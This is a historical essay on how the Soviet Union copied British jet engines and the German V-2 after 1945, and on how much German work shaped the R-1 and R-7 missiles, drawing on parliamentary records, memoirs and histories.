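The MiG-15s that made the B-29 look obsolete also had copied engines. In the spring of 1946 the Soviet Union asked to buy two models of British jet engine from Rolls-Royce, the Nene and the smaller Derwent, and the right to manufacture them. The Nene was then among the most powerful jet engines in the world. Soviet factories were already copying captured German engines, but the copies wore out quickly because wartime Germany had lacked the metals for durable ones.

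The British government refused to sell the manufacturing rights, including the drawings and production data. A junior minister told Parliament that the engines were no longer on the secret list and that refusing a license would have gone against general export policy (Hansard, 1948). The government still hesitated for months. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair*, Moscow hinted that Britain could lose supplies of Soviet timber if it refused. The Air Ministry was not worried, because Rolls-Royce was confident of staying several steps ahead of any customer. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, warned that the Soviets might be making copies within three to five years, and exclaimed at one meeting, "How mad we are!"

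Rolls-Royce received permission to sell 10 Nenes in September 1946 and 15 more in March 1947, according to Hansard (1948). It also sold 30 Derwents. Seventeen Soviet engineers went to its factory in Derby to learn to maintain and repair the engines. The Soviet copyists were better placed than Tupolev had been, because they had dozens of new, legally bought engines and could run some to destruction while they took others apart.

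### Matching the turbine alloy

A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and sends the hot gas through a turbine, which drives the compressor. The gas then leaves at the back and pushes the aircraft forward. The turbine blades spin at more than 12,000 revolutions a minute in very hot gas. Under these conditions metal slowly stretches, a process called creep, and a blade that grows too long can hit the casing.

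Rolls-Royce used Nimonic 80, an alloy of nickel and chromium with small amounts of aluminum and titanium. Heat treatment makes the added metals form tiny particles that strengthen the alloy. Soviet specialists analyzed the materials and drew the parts in metric units fairly quickly but struggled to find a substitute for Nimonic. They eventually produced an alloy called KhN 80T, which was as strong as Nimonic 80 at high temperatures but less resistant to creep.

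The RD-500 was the Soviet copy of the Derwent, a scaled-down Nene, so engineers copying the two engines faced similar problems. They first ran the RD-500 on 31 December 1947. It burned fuel unevenly, possibly because they had changed the fuel and starting systems, and the uneven burning cracked the combustion chambers. If the changes were responsible, this was the kind of fault Stalin had feared they would cause in the copy of the B-29. The RD-500 passed a 100-hour test in September 1948, but production engines never lasted nearly that long in service. Inspectors rejected 30 percent of the turbine blades, and up to 40 percent of the early engines needed individual adjustment before delivery.

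The factory did learn to build the engine faster:

| Date | Working hours to build one RD-500 |
|---|---|
| 1947 | 20,000 |
| November 1948 | 7,900 |
| March 1949 | 4,734 |
| Target | 4,000 |

The British engine did not change between 1947 and 1949, so nearly all of this improvement came from practice in the Soviet factory.

### How long the Nene copy took

The Soviet copy of the Nene was the RD-45. Smithsonian magazine reports that exact copies were in the first MiG-15s 18 months after the first shipment, which would be about mid-1948. But according to Hansard (1953), the junior minister A. R. W. Low told Parliament that the MiG-15 prototype known to the British in July 1948 had a Rolls-Royce Nene. He said that the copy was being produced in quantity, and the fighter had reached Soviet squadrons, by October 1949 at the latest. The 18-month figure may therefore refer to an aircraft with an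 engine Britain had sold rather than a copy.

By Low's dates, the Soviets took at most 34 months from the first delivery, in December 1946, to make the copy in quantity. That is slightly less than three years, the low end of Bevin's estimate.

Low also said that the Soviets already had a fighter ready for a high-speed engine, so its progress depended on the engine. Buying British engines let them fly the MiG-15 while their factories were still learning to make the copy, and then put the copy into an aircraft they had already tested.

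Duncan Sandys, the British minister of supply, estimated in Hansard (1953) that the sale had cut Britain's lead in such engines by about two years. Low based this on a lead of five years in 1946 and three years or less in 1949. The estimate assumes that Britain would have kept its whole lead without the sale, although Soviet engineers were also working on German designs. Sandys and Low were Conservatives attacking a decision by the previous Labour government, so they had reason to choose a high figure. But the copy quickly replaced the German-type engines in front-line fighters, which suggests that the sale saved the Soviets substantial time.

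George Wigg, a Labour member of Parliament, defended the sale, arguing that the real secret was know-how, which the Soviets could not get from an engine. The trouble with turbine blades partly supports his argument. But a fighter engine that wears out quickly can still be useful if factories can supply plenty of replacements. Wigg also suggested that the Nene might have distracted Soviet engineers from German engines with axial compressors, in which air flows straight through rows of blades. Low replied that he had found no evidence that the Soviets had reduced their work on those engines.

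### From the RD-45 to the VK-1

Vladimir Klimov's design bureau later enlarged the engine. The new version, the VK-1, had bigger combustion chambers and a bigger turbine, and its metals were closer to those of the British original.

| | Nene | VK-1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air flow, kilograms per second | 41 | 45 | +10% |
| Thrust, kilonewtons | 22.2 | 26.5 | +19% |
| Weight, kilograms | 726 | 872 | +20% |

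The VK-1's thrust and weight rose by almost the same proportion, so its thrust-to-weight ratio barely changed. The extra thrust still helped a fighter, because the rest of the aircraft did not become 20 percent heavier. Later MiG-15s, the MiG-17 and the Il-28 bomber used the VK-1.

In 1951 British specialists examined parts of MiG-15 engines captured in Korea. They identified the engines as copies of the Nene and found that some had been developed to give more thrust, according to Hansard (1951). The same year General Hoyt Vandenberg of the US Air Force told a secret Senate hearing that the Soviet version was "superior to any jet engine we have today."

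By then Rolls-Royce was working on the Avon, an axial-flow engine, and American officials worried that the Soviets would get hold of one and copy it too. On May Day 1954, large new Soviet bombers flew over Moscow with axial-flow engines that appeared far more powerful than the Avon. Soviet engineers had tested the new engine in the air on a converted Tu-4.

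## From the captured V-2 to the Soviet R-1 missile

Unlike the engineers who copied the B-29 from three complete aircraft with nobody to explain them, those who copied the V-2 started with heaps of parts but could hire Germans who knew how some of the parts worked.

Soviet engineers examined their first V-2 wreckage in 1944, after the Red Army reached a German test range in Poland. They laid out the pieces in a Moscow conference room and worked out the missile's layout within about two months. Its engine had a thrust of 27 tons, while the most powerful Soviet rocket engine produced 1.5 tons. The head of the aviation industry asked his leading aircraft designers, including Tupolev, about missiles. They saw no military use for them in the near future, and he disbanded the engineers' group that November.

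### What the Americans left behind

Wernher von Braun, who had led the V-2's development, surrendered to the Americans. On 20 June 1945 he and about 1,000 other engineers and family members moved west, just ahead of the Red Army, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists*. The Americans also had the team's records from 13 years of work and had shipped out parts for at least 100 missiles from the Mittelwerk, an underground factory near Nordhausen, in Thuringia, where the Germans had forced concentration camp prisoners to build V-2s.

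Soviet troops had occupied Peenemünde, the German rocket research center on the Baltic coast, by early May. They found wrecked test stands and no senior staff. The Americans handed over Thuringia at the beginning of July, and Soviet engineers who reached the Mittelwerk two weeks later found V-2s in various stages of assembly. At Lehesten, in the south of the province, they found an almost intact stand for testing V-2 engines and an underground store of more than 50 combustion chambers that the Germans had already tested. Engine firings resumed on 6 September.

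According to veterans cited in RussianSpaceWeb's *Soviet rocket research in Germany after World War II*, American troops lent a Soviet artillery unit a V-2 launching manual and an armored launch-control vehicle, and left the unit a training version of the missile.

### The institutes in Thuringia

In July 1945 Boris Chertok, a 33-year-old guidance engineer, set up the Institute Rabe in the town of Bleicherode, with a German as co-director. Its main task was to reconstruct the V-2's guidance system, which was the most complicated part of the missile and had the most documents missing. Chertok and his colleagues worked for the Soviet aviation ministry, which had told its engineers in Germany to register machinery first and not to spend too much time on designs, RussianSpaceWeb reports. They turned to artillery officers for support, who thought of missiles as bigger versions of their own rockets.

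Few of the Germans living near Bleicherode had worked on the V-2, so Chertok sent agents into the American zone to recruit people who had. They offered good pay, generous rations and the chance to stay in Germany, which the Americans did not offer. One agent tried to recruit von Braun, but the US military intercepted the agent and sent him back.

Chertok's best recruit was Helmut Gröttrup, a physicist who had been assistant to the head of guidance and telemetry at Peenemünde. Gröttrup made at least two secret trips to discuss terms and moved to Bleicherode with his family in September 1945. Historians have suggested that he held left-wing views and did not want a minor place on von Braun's team. Chertok told Smithsonian magazine that Gröttrup came mainly because he, and especially his wife, Irmgard, wanted to stay in Germany. The institute gave him his own bureau, a large house and $1,250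 a month. He began by writing a technical history of Peenemünde, which Chertok considered the most complete account of how its engineers had solved their problems.

In early 1946 General Lev Gaidukov, who supervised the work for the Communist Party, combined the scattered groups into the Institute Nordhausen. He became its director and made Korolev his deputy and chief engineer. Its main sites were these:

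| Site | Work |
|---|---|
| Sömmerda | Reconstructing the drawings and translating them into Russian |
| Montania works, Nordhausen, and Lehesten | Assembling and testing engines, under Glushko |
| Kleinbodungen | Assembling complete missiles |
| Sondershausen | Guidance and electrical equipment |
| Bleicherode | Headquarters and trajectory calculations |

By October 1946 the institute had 733 Soviet specialists and between 5,000 and 7,000 Germans. A German engineer with a degree received 60 eggs, five pounds of butter and 12 pounds of meat every two weeks, extraordinary rations for Germany at the time. Chertok argues in *The Institute Nordhausen* that nobody could have provided such working conditions on this scale in the Soviet Union in the first two years after the war.

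### Rebuilding the missile

Vasily Mishin, who later became Korolev's deputy, tracked down an archive of V-2 documents in Czechoslovakia. Chertok remembered it as a large haul that got the work at Sömmerda started, but according to RussianSpaceWeb it lacked the general drawings. Engineers had to fill the gaps by measuring parts and asking the Germans. Gröttrup's staff got some components from firms in the western zones in exchange for food, tobacco and alcohol.

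The instruments were the worst bottleneck. In an argument with Korolev, the guidance specialist Nikolai Pilyugin said that any Soviet aircraft factory could rivet a missile body as well as the Germans, but that nobody yet knew how to make the instruments. Siemens had supplied the original gyroscopes, which sense whether a missile is turning away from its course. The institute ordered 20 replacement sets from the optical company Zeiss, which delivered the last of them in September 1946. Two of the institute's German experts, Kurt Magnus and Johannes Hoch, warned that these would be less precise than the Siemens originals. Chertok wrote that he and his colleagues were not very worried at the time, but that later flight tests showed the Germans were right.

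By October the institute had assembled 12 missiles and tested their systems with each missile lying on its side. Each had at least ten faults. Some circuits stayed open when they should have closed, and others shorted, which sent smoke out of the missile and shut down the power. Chertok blamed inexperienced testers for some of the faults and the unreliable German electrical system for the rest. To trace the faults, the testers had to learn how the circuits worked together, which they could not have learned from drawings alone. The institute also built extra sets of test equipment for laboratories in Moscow, and two special trains from which crews could test and launch missiles anywhere with a railroad track.

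### The deportation of October 1946

The Soviet government had several reasons to end the work in Germany. The Allies had agreed to dismantle the German arms industry, but the Soviet Union was rebuilding part of it. An artillery officer, Aleksandr Mrykin, complained in May 1946 that too many Germans knew about Soviet plans for later missiles. Stalin's missile decree that month ordered the work moved to the Soviet Union by the end of the year, but officials kept this from the Germans.

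Ivan Serov, Beria's deputy in Germany, organized the removal. He asked the institute's managers to list the Germans they wanted and told them to get these people drunk at a farewell banquet to soften the shock. The managers held it at a restaurant in Bleicherode, with free drinks for the Germans and none for their Soviet hosts. A few hours later, before dawn on 22 October (Chertok dates it a day later), soldiers with trucks and interpreters woke the families and told them to pack.

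Irmgard Gröttrup said she could not let her children starve and would not go without her two cows. Serov's staff added a freight car with hay for the cows. A woman who ran the institute's archive complained to Chertok that nobody had arrested her. Chertok thought she was perhaps the only volunteer on the train. Her husband was a prisoner of war in the Soviet Union, and she hoped to find him there.

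Serov's list for the operation named about 2,200 specialists in aviation, atomic research, radar, chemistry and rocketry. With their families, the total came to between 6,000 and 7,000 people. The plan set aside 500 places for rocket specialists, but the Soviet Union ended up with far fewer. Western accounts differ on the number. Russian records show 177, including 24 with doctorates and 27 workers, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *German A-4 team in Moscow*.

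NII-88, Korolev's institute at Podlipki, near Moscow, received 136 of the German rocket specialists. It sent 73 of them to Gorodomlya, an island in a lake northwest of Moscow, and housed most of the others in villas and vacation homes near Podlipki. Another 23 went to Glushko's engine bureau, and a third group to a guidance institute. The ministries fought over the Germans as they did over the measuring instruments, and Gröttrup found that about 30 of his former staff had gone to other employers.

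NII-88 paid Gröttrup 8,500 rubles a month, while Korolev earned 6,000 and an average Soviet engineer about 1,000. This pay is better evidence of what the government hoped to get from the Germans than of what they contributed, though *The Forgotten Rocketeers* (Kokonos and Johnson, 2019) treats it as a sign of how much the Soviet program depended on them. Gröttrup went on strike in April 1947 because he was frustrated by uncooperative colleagues and by how little he could find out about the institute's work, and he did not return full time until July.

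### Eleven launches at Kapustin Yar

In the autumn of 1947 the Germans and the Soviet engineers took their V-2s to Kapustin Yar, a new test range on the steppe southeast of Stalingrad. Soldiers were still building it when the missile train arrived. Many of the roughly 2,200 people there lived in railroad cars and tents.

The first V-2 took off on 18 October. When news came that it had flown most of the way to the target, Dmitry Ustinov, the minister of armaments, hugged Korolev and danced with him. They learned only later that it had landed about 30 kilometers to the left of the target. Two days later the second missile veered into the clouds. Someone joked over the loudspeakers that it had fallen near the large city of Saratov. Serov, who was there, ordered an investigation at once, and the engineers took this as a threat. The missile had missed its target by 181 kilometers but had not reached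 Saratov.

Ustinov turned to the Germans, and Gröttrup sent for two of his colleagues from NII-88. Their escort tried to get them drunk on the plane so that they would not work out where the secret range was. The two men, Magnus and Hoch, soon found the cause of the guidance failure. The results below come from Zak, in *Tests of the A-4 rocket in Kapustin Yar*:

| Date, 1947 | Assembled in | Distance flown, km | Result |
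|---|---|---|---|
| 18 October | Soviet Union | 207 | 30 km off target |
| 20 October | Soviet Union | 231 | 181 km off target |
| 23 October | Soviet Union | 29 | Broke up |
| 28 October | Soviet Union | 274 | 4 km off target |
| 31 October | Soviet Union | 2 | Rolled and crashed |
| 2 November | Germany | 260 | 8 km off target |
| 3 November | Germany | 2 | Rolled and lost its fins |
| 4 November | Soviet Union | 269 | 1.1 km off target |
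| 10 November | Germany | 24 | Lost control |
| 13 November | Germany | 270 | 80 meters off target |
| 13 November | Germany | 262 | 700 meters off target |

After Magnus and Hoch's work, all five missiles that flew the full distance landed within about eight kilometers of the target. That is good evidence that the two men fixed the fault, although five is a small sample. Four other missiles failed within 30 kilometers of the launch site, so the V-2 still had other weaknesses.

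Three of the five missiles assembled in Germany reached the target area, compared with two of the six assembled in the Soviet Union. Both launches before the repair used missiles from the Soviet batch, so the difference doesn't prove that the Soviet workers were less careful.

### Korolev's objection to copying

Korolev thought that duplicating the V-2 was a waste of time. It had a short range and was awkward to handle in the field, and he already knew how he wanted to improve it. Early in 1946, while Korolev was still in Germany, Mishin and another engineer began work on the R-2, a stretched V-2 with a more powerful engine and a range of 600 kilometers. In January 1947 Korolev asked the government to start the R-2 project immediately. The government told him to build the R-1 first.

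Ustinov had explained this policy at Bleicherode in August 1946. Chertok recalled him saying that Soviet industry had to reproduce the German missile accurately before it made its own, and that he knew some of his listeners disliked the idea. He told them to first "prove that you can do as well," and said anyone who refused could look for other work. Stalin also wanted to copy first, as he had with the Tu-4.

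The Soviet Union copied the V-2 partly because it had so few of them. The Americans could launch 25 in 1946 and learn from each one. Soviet engineers had parts for perhaps 20, and the army needed some of those to train its first missile unit. Copying also made faults easier to trace. If an R-1 failed in a way that the V-2 had not, the engineers could suspect Soviet parts or workmanship before they questioned the design. With a new missile, they would have had to suspect the design as well from the start.

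Ustinov also wanted to build an industry, and on this point he had the stronger case. The R-2 would need much the same alloys, gyroscopes, pumps and valves as the R-1, from the same inexperienced suppliers. If Korolev had skipped the R-1, those suppliers would have made their early mistakes on the R-2. The policy didn't stop Korolev from working on his own missile either, since his engineers continued to design the R-2 while they prepared the R-1 for production.

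### Why the R-1 took until 1950

The R-1 had a range of about 270 kilometers. It looked almost the same as the V-2 and used the same propellants, alcohol and liquid oxygen, but its designers slightly changed the tail and the instrument compartment. The main difference was that Soviet factories had to make the whole missile from Soviet materials. Korolev warned the government that this would take more than replacing German materials with Soviet ones.

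German metallurgists had developed most of the alloys, but Soviet plants had to work out how to produce them, as Zak points out in *R-1 rocket*. The guidance system was another major obstacle. The V-2's suppliers had been spread across Germany and the countries it occupied, so Soviet engineers could not restart production by moving one factory east.

NII-88 was poorly equipped to fill these gaps quickly. It had taken over an old artillery plant where the roofs leaked, the heating did not work and engineers used packing cases as drawing tables. Crates of equipment from Germany rusted in the snow beside the tracks, and many drawings disappeared on the way or ended up with rival ministries. The institute was also losing staff, with 1,832 people quitting in 1946 alone.

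Korolev also had no authority over most of his suppliers, which belonged to other ministries. He got around this by holding regular meetings with the five other chief designers, most of whom he had come to know in Germany. This Council of Chief Designers had no official standing, but its members could settle technical questions among themselves without going through their ministries.

The first R-1 took off in September 1948 and veered about 50 degrees off course. The second also failed. The third reached the target area on 10 October. Zak writes that the factory delivered 12 missiles that autumn and that crews launched nine of them, seven of which reached the target area. If so, every launch after the first two succeeded. Knowledge (XXG), an online encyclopedia, describes a much worse start, with six of the first ten missiles failing to leave the pad. Both accounts may be right if the crews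 repaired some of those missiles and tried again.

The army adopted the R-1 on 28 November 1950, according to Wikipedia's *R-1 (missile)*. That was four and a half years after Stalin's decree:

| Stage | Months |
|---|---|
| From the decree to the first V-2 launch | 17 |
| From there to the first R-1 launch | 11 |
| From there to adoption by the army | 26 |

The Soviet Union therefore spent nearly half the time turning an R-1 that could fly into one that soldiers could rely on.

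Astronautix's *R-1* says that the Soviet Union needed eight years to absorb the German technology and put the missile into service, a figure that is hard to reconcile with adoption in 1950. According to the article, the difficulties confirmed the Germans' opinion in 1946 that Soviet industry was 15 years behind. But the time a country takes to copy a missile with expert help is a poor measure of how long it would have needed to develop one alone.

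The R-1 was a disappointing weapon. By Astronautix's figures, it carried a payload of 815 kilograms and could miss by eight kilometers in range and four to the side. With conventional explosives, it could hardly have hit anything smaller than a city. Kokonos and Johnson think it was outdated by the time it worked properly and that its real value was the experience of building it. Korolev similarly said that the most valuable achievement of the years in Germany was a team of people who could work together.

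### Gröttrup's later years

The Germans had no part in most of that team's later work. NII-88 began moving the remaining specialists from the Moscow area to Gorodomlya Island in the summer of 1947, and Gröttrup followed in February 1948. By the start of 1949, all but two of the 172 Germans working for the armaments ministry were on the island. They had reasonable housing and built a tennis court, but they needed a permit and an escort to leave.

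They designed missiles there that they could not build or test. Chertok told Smithsonian magazine that Korolev had seen the Germans as possible competitors from the beginning, and Glushko kept his distance from them too. At the end of 1950 Gröttrup resigned as head of the group, hoping none of his colleagues would agree to replace him. Hoch took the job but left for Moscow four days later with five supporters to work on anti-aircraft missiles.

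The first group of Germans went home in 1951. The Gröttrups left in November 1953 and managed to reach West Germany. The Americans offered Gröttrup a job again, but he stayed in Germany and made a career in electronics.

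## How much of the R-7 missile was German

The R-1 was a copy of the V-2, and its first successors grew out of it. But Korolev's R-7 weighed more than 20 times as much as a V-2, and Soviet engineers could not have reached its range just by enlarging the German design. Four years after Gröttrup went home, the R-7 became the first missile to fly an intercontinental distance. Many people in the West assumed that Germans had designed it, and a senior NATO official reportedly said, "We captured the wrong Germans," according to Smithsonian magazine.

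### Why a bigger V-2 would not fly farther

The speed a rocket can gain depends on how fast the exhaust leaves the engine and how much of the rocket's weight is propellant. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published the relationship in 1903. Chertok writes in *A Debt to My Generation* that it eventually reached high school textbooks.

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln (launch weight ÷ weight with empty tanks)

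Engineers call the fraction in parentheses the mass ratio. A V-2 weighed about 12.8 tons at launch and 4 tons with empty tanks, so its mass ratio was 3.2. Its exhaust speed averaged about 2.1 kilometers per second:

2.1 × ln 3.2 ≈ 2.4 kilometers per second

Gravity and air resistance took away about 0.8 of this. The remaining 1.6 kilometers per second was enough to fly about 300 kilometers.

Doubling the weight of every part of the V-2, including the propellant, would leave its mass ratio at 3.2. The missile could carry a heavier warhead, but its top speed and range would be about the same.

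A range of 8,000 kilometers requires about 6.8 kilometers per second when the engine stops. If the losses were the same as the V-2's, the missile would have to gain 7.6 kilometers per second:

e^(7.6 ÷ 2.1) ≈ 37

With the V-2's exhaust speed, the engine, tanks, guidance system and warhead together could make up only about 2.7 percent of the launch weight, compared with 31 percent in the V-2 itself.

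| Design | Exhaust speed, km per second | Mass ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| One stage, V-2 engine | 2.1 | 37 |
| One stage, kerosene engine | 2.5 | 21 |
| Two stages, kerosene engines | 2.5 | 4.6 for each stage |

Soviet engineers expected that burning kerosene instead of alcohol would make the exhaust about 20 percent faster. Staging helped even more, because a staged missile drops empty tanks and engines on the way up and the remaining propellant does not have to accelerate them. The speeds gained by the stages add up. At the same exhaust speed, two stages that each have a mass ratio (mass at ignition divided by mass at burnout) of 4.6 gain as much speed as a single stage with a mass ratio of about 21.

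A ratio of 4.6 was still well above the V-2's, and the first stage had to lift the second as well as itself, so the designers also needed lighter tanks. The V-2's tanks sat inside a separate steel shell, which is unnecessary if the tank walls are strong enough to serve as the missile's skin.

### The designs from Gorodomlya

Gröttrup's group worked on staging and light propellant tanks but kept alcohol as the fuel. The armaments ministry had set up the group's workplace on Gorodomlya Island in August 1946 to employ Germans while isolating them from the rest of NII-88, according to Zak's *History of the Gorodomlya Island*. The island had an electronics laboratory, a wind tunnel and an engine test stand. But the Germans had very little contact with Soviet industry and could not get suppliers to make the parts for a complete missile.

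In June 1947, Gröttrup proposed the G-1, a missile designed to fly 600 kilometers, twice as far as the V-2. Both of its tanks doubled as the missile's skin. Gas from the combustion chamber drove the propellant pumps, which saved about 180 kilograms of equipment. Some of the guidance equipment stayed on the ground and steered the missile by radio. The warhead separated from the body, so only the warhead had to survive the heat of reentry.

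Korolev's R-2 had the same range as the German G-1 and also had a separable warhead, but it kept more of the V-2's design, and only its alcohol tank doubled as the missile's outer skin. Both designs began at the institute in Thuringia in 1946, when Chertok told Gröttrup's bureau to start on proposals for longer-range missiles. Zak writes that the Germans proposed the separable warhead before the R-2 adopted it, so Korolev's group may well have taken the idea from them.

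At a review in September 1947, Gröttrup asked NII-88 to develop the G-1 and the R-2 independently. Mishin objected that Soviet factories could build the R-2 soon, while the G-1 would require them to change how they made and tested missiles. The institute asked the Germans for a more detailed plan and assigned Soviet engineers to help with the calculations, which seems to have slowed the R-2. By December 1948 the Germans had raised the G-1's planned range to 810 kilometers. One Soviet reviewer said the Germans deserved "praise and honor," but NII-88 still did not agree to build the missile.

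They had meanwhile begun the G-2, which would carry one ton 2,500 kilometers. Three engines would fire at launch, and the missile would drop two of them in flight. It would steer by varying the thrust of its engines, whereas the V-2 used graphite vanes in the exhaust. The ministry stopped this work in 1949.

That April, Ustinov, the armaments minister, came to the island himself to give the Germans their next assignment, a missile that could carry three tons 3,000 kilometers. He did not tell them that Korolev was already designing the R-3 to the same requirement. RussianSpaceWeb suggests that Ustinov distrusted Korolev's authority and wanted a second opinion.

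The Germans considered about ten layouts in three months and chose a slim cone with one engine, which they called the G-4. The cone would be stable in flight without fins. They calculated that the missile would weigh 71 tons with propellant and 7 tons without, including the warhead. Its mass ratio would have been about 10, three times the V-2's, but nobody built a G-4 to test whether it could be that light.

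### The review of December 1949

Korolev's R-3 was similar to the G-4 in several ways:

| | G-4 | R-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch weight | About 71 tons | 71 tons |
| Shape | Cone | Cylinder |
| Fuel | Alcohol | Kerosene |
| Engine thrust | 100 tons | 120 tons |
| Tanks | Serve as skin | Serve as skin |
| Fins | None | None |
| Warhead | Separable | Separable |

Korolev's group finished its 20-volume plan for the R-3 in June 1949, before the Germans handed over their results in July. The R-3 and the G-4 therefore probably resembled each other because both groups worked to the same requirement and knew the V-2. But Korolev visited the island with other senior engineers in October and took back the latest work on the G-4, so he had seen the German design well before he began the R-7.

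NII-88's scientific council met on 7 December 1949 to consider the R-3. Astronautix's *G-4* says the council severely criticized Korolev's plan and found the German G-4 superior. Korolev's colleagues and his old organization wrote histories that describe a panel of experts enthusiastically approving the R-3. They had reason to present him well, but the council's next decisions fit their version better. Even by Astronautix's account, it authorized work on kerosene engines, a smaller experimental missile called the R-3A, and clustered rockets, all of which came from Korolev's plan. It gave the Germans nothing to build. The R-3 never flew either, because Korolev moved on to an intercontinental missile.

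In March 1950 the ministry cut off the Germans' access to classified material, and in April it ended their work on long-range missiles. Soviet visitors still asked about the G-4, and young Soviet engineers came to work beside its designers. Gröttrup called himself a "walking dictionary." Most of the group went home in June 1952.

Chertok blamed Korolev's ambition for the Germans' exclusion. Zak thinks this overlooks how Stalin's government worked, since Ustinov could simply have ordered Korolev to work under Gröttrup. In January 1949 the Academy of Sciences called for a campaign against "kowtowing to the West," and no official would have wanted to put a German in charge of a secret weapon. Zak's explanation is more convincing, although Korolev was surely glad that the Germans were excluded.

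### Engines and injectors

The R-7 had a central core surrounded by four boosters. Each of the five had a main engine that burned kerosene and liquid oxygen in four combustion chambers, with one set of pumps feeding all four. The Soyuz rockets that Russia still launches descend from the R-7 and use later versions of these engines.

Przybilski (2002) argues in *The Germans and the Development of Rocket Engines in the USSR*, using Moscow archives and interviews with the German specialists, that even the Soyuz engines are based on German work. The best evidence is the ED-140, a small experimental chamber. According to Astronautix, the Germans helped Glushko's bureau build it, and engineers fired it 100 times between the summer of 1949 and April 1950. It had only seven tons of thrust but ran at a pressure of 60 atmospheres, compared with about 15 in the V-2. Higher pressure lets the gas expand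 more and leave the engine faster. The R-7's engines also ran at about 60 atmospheres, so the Germans had helped test one of the conditions those engines required.

Glushko planned the RD-110, the R-3's 120-ton engine, as an enlarged V-2 engine with a single large chamber. His bureau tested the chamber, but the engine never flew. Fuel tended to burn unevenly in large chambers, creating pressure waves that could destroy them. After his German specialists left in 1950, Glushko switched to four smaller chambers for the R-7.

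The injectors, which spray fuel and oxygen into the chamber, are harder to trace. The V-2 used 18 cup-shaped burners, while each R-7 chamber had a flat plate with hundreds of small injectors. Engineers at Peenemünde had tried a flat plate but had not perfected it when the war ended. In the 1930s, Glushko had developed injectors that swirled the propellants, along with chambers cooled by their own propellant. Both countries therefore had relevant experience, and the injectors alone do not show which mattered more.

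Soviet engineers chose kerosene as the fuel. Gröttrup's German group stayed with alcohol, as von Braun's did for years in the United States, partly because kerosene burned hotter and made the combustion chamber harder to cool.

Glushko also made little use of some of his Germans. Smithsonian magazine reports that he took them off an improved V-2 engine and gave them minor jobs, such as designing foundations for industrial buildings. But they had already helped his factory start making large engines. *German influence in USSR* says that the Germans helped develop engine production, and that Soviet rocketry began to grow independently when they returned home. Glushko had learned to build big engines by copying and improving the V-2's, so the R-7's engines probably owed more to Germany than any other major part of the missile did.

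### Tikhonravov's clusters

Mikhail Tikhonravov, who had designed the first Soviet liquid-fuel rocket in the early 1930s, worked after the war at NII-4, a military research institute. In September 1947 he set up a small group there to study multistage rockets. Its engineers did hundreds of calculations by hand and compared two arrangements.

Tikhonravov considered two ways to arrange the rockets in a multistage missile. In the first, the stages stood on top of each other, and the upper engine started after the lower stage had fallen away. Tikhonravov doubted that Soviet engineers could soon make an engine that would start reliably in a near vacuum. A tall stack would also be hard to manufacture. In the second arrangement, which he called a packet, the rockets stood side by side and all their engines started on the ground, where the crew could see whether they were working. The missile would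 drop the outer rockets when they ran out of propellant.

Anatoly Blagonravov, the president of the Academy of Artillery Sciences, refused to let Tikhonravov present the idea at its annual meeting. He changed his mind the next day but warned Tikhonravov that "we will blush together." Tikhonravov gave the lecture on 14 July 1948. Most of the audience disliked it, and one officer suggested that NII-4 must not have enough to do. Korolev told Tikhonravov that they had serious things to discuss.

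In his plan for the R-3 the next year, Korolev recommended a cluster for a later missile that would fly 8,000 kilometers. He had also studied the A-9/A-10, a German wartime proposal for a two-stage missile with a range of about 5,200 kilometers. But that design stacked one stage on top of the other, and he preferred Tikhonravov's cluster.

The clustered stages are the part of the R-7 most clearly of Soviet origin. Tikhonravov's group reported on clusters in December 1947, and Korolev's path from that work to the R-7 is well documented. The Germans also thought about clusters. Their G-2 dropped two of its engines, and in 1949 Gröttrup's group considered tying three G-1s together.

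### The conical boosters

The R-7's four boosters tapered toward the top. Olaf Przybilski, a historian at the Technical University of Dresden, pointed out in 1997 how much they looked like the cones Gröttrup's group had proposed. Korolev's later N1 moon rocket was also conical. Astronautix goes further and calls the R-7 essentially a cluster of G-4s or R-3As.

Korolev had the chance to borrow the G-4's conical shape, but the cone had a different purpose on each missile. The Germans chose it to keep a single rocket stable without fins. The R-7's boosters, which still had small fins, needed wide bases for their engines and narrow tops that could lean against the core and push it upward. An engineer arranging four boosters around a core could have arrived at this shape without seeing the G-4, though the German calculations might have made him more confident in it.

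Astronautix also lists a sharp-nosed warhead and an oxygen tank placed above the fuel tank among the features that Korolev took from the G-4. The tank arrangement does match. But by the same article's account, the Soviet engineers wanted the sharp nose because they feared that an enemy could intercept a slower, blunt one. The Germans preferred the blunt nose and were right. When the R-7 first flew its full range in August 1957, its warhead broke up in the atmosphere, and the designers later gave it a blunter nose.

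### Steering, guidance and launching

The V-2 steered with graphite vanes that slowed the exhaust and wasted thrust. Gröttrup's group planned to steer the G-4 by swiveling its main engine by up to four degrees, and to stop it from rolling with a movable nozzle that used exhaust from the pumps. Korolev's own bureau instead developed 12 small swiveling chambers for the R-7, two on each booster and four on the core. Small chambers could also keep firing briefly after the core's main engine stopped, which helped set the final speed precisely. The two groups solved the same problem in different ways, so this looks like parallel development.

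The German origins of the guidance system are better documented. In the first Soviet V-2 tests, engineers tried Hawaii-Viktoria, a German radio system that corrected a missile's sideways drift. One of the engineers, Mikhail Borisenko, later improved it. The radio guidance planned for the R-3 built on the same research. Nikolai Pilyugin also drew directly on work by Johannes Hoch for an electronic device that simulated how the R-2 would respond to steering. Hoch knew nothing about the R-2's tests. The R-7 combined Pilyugin's gyroscopes with radio corrections from the ground. By then Soviet institutes had been developing both technologies for years, but they had learned the basic methods from German equipment and specialists.

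The R-7's launch system was Soviet. Crews stood a V-2 on a small table that they could move by truck, and the R-3 would also have used mobile platforms. Vladimir Barmin's bureau instead suspended the R-7 over a pit from four steel arms, which held the missile near the tops of its boosters and swung away as it rose. Neither the V-2 nor any of the Gorodomlya designs required anything like this, although Barmin knew German ground equipment well from studying German anti-aircraft missiles in Berlin in 1946.

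### What the witnesses could know

Smithsonian magazine quotes Chertok's judgment that the R-7 had no German "birth marks." Willy Ley, a German-born rocket writer and colleague of von Braun, also denied that the Germans had introduced innovations in the Soviet Union. Siddiqi considers German help essential in 1945 and 1946 but only marginally influential after 1947. His view is not independent of Chertok's, since he edited the English edition of Chertok's memoirs and relied heavily on them for his own history.

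Chertok had worked for Korolev for 20 years and was proud of the R-7, but he gave the Germans generous credit for their work in Thuringia and for fixing the V-2's guidance in 1947, so he was not simply hostile to them. He is a good witness to how Korolev's bureau organized its work, though a weaker one on where its many designers got their ideas.

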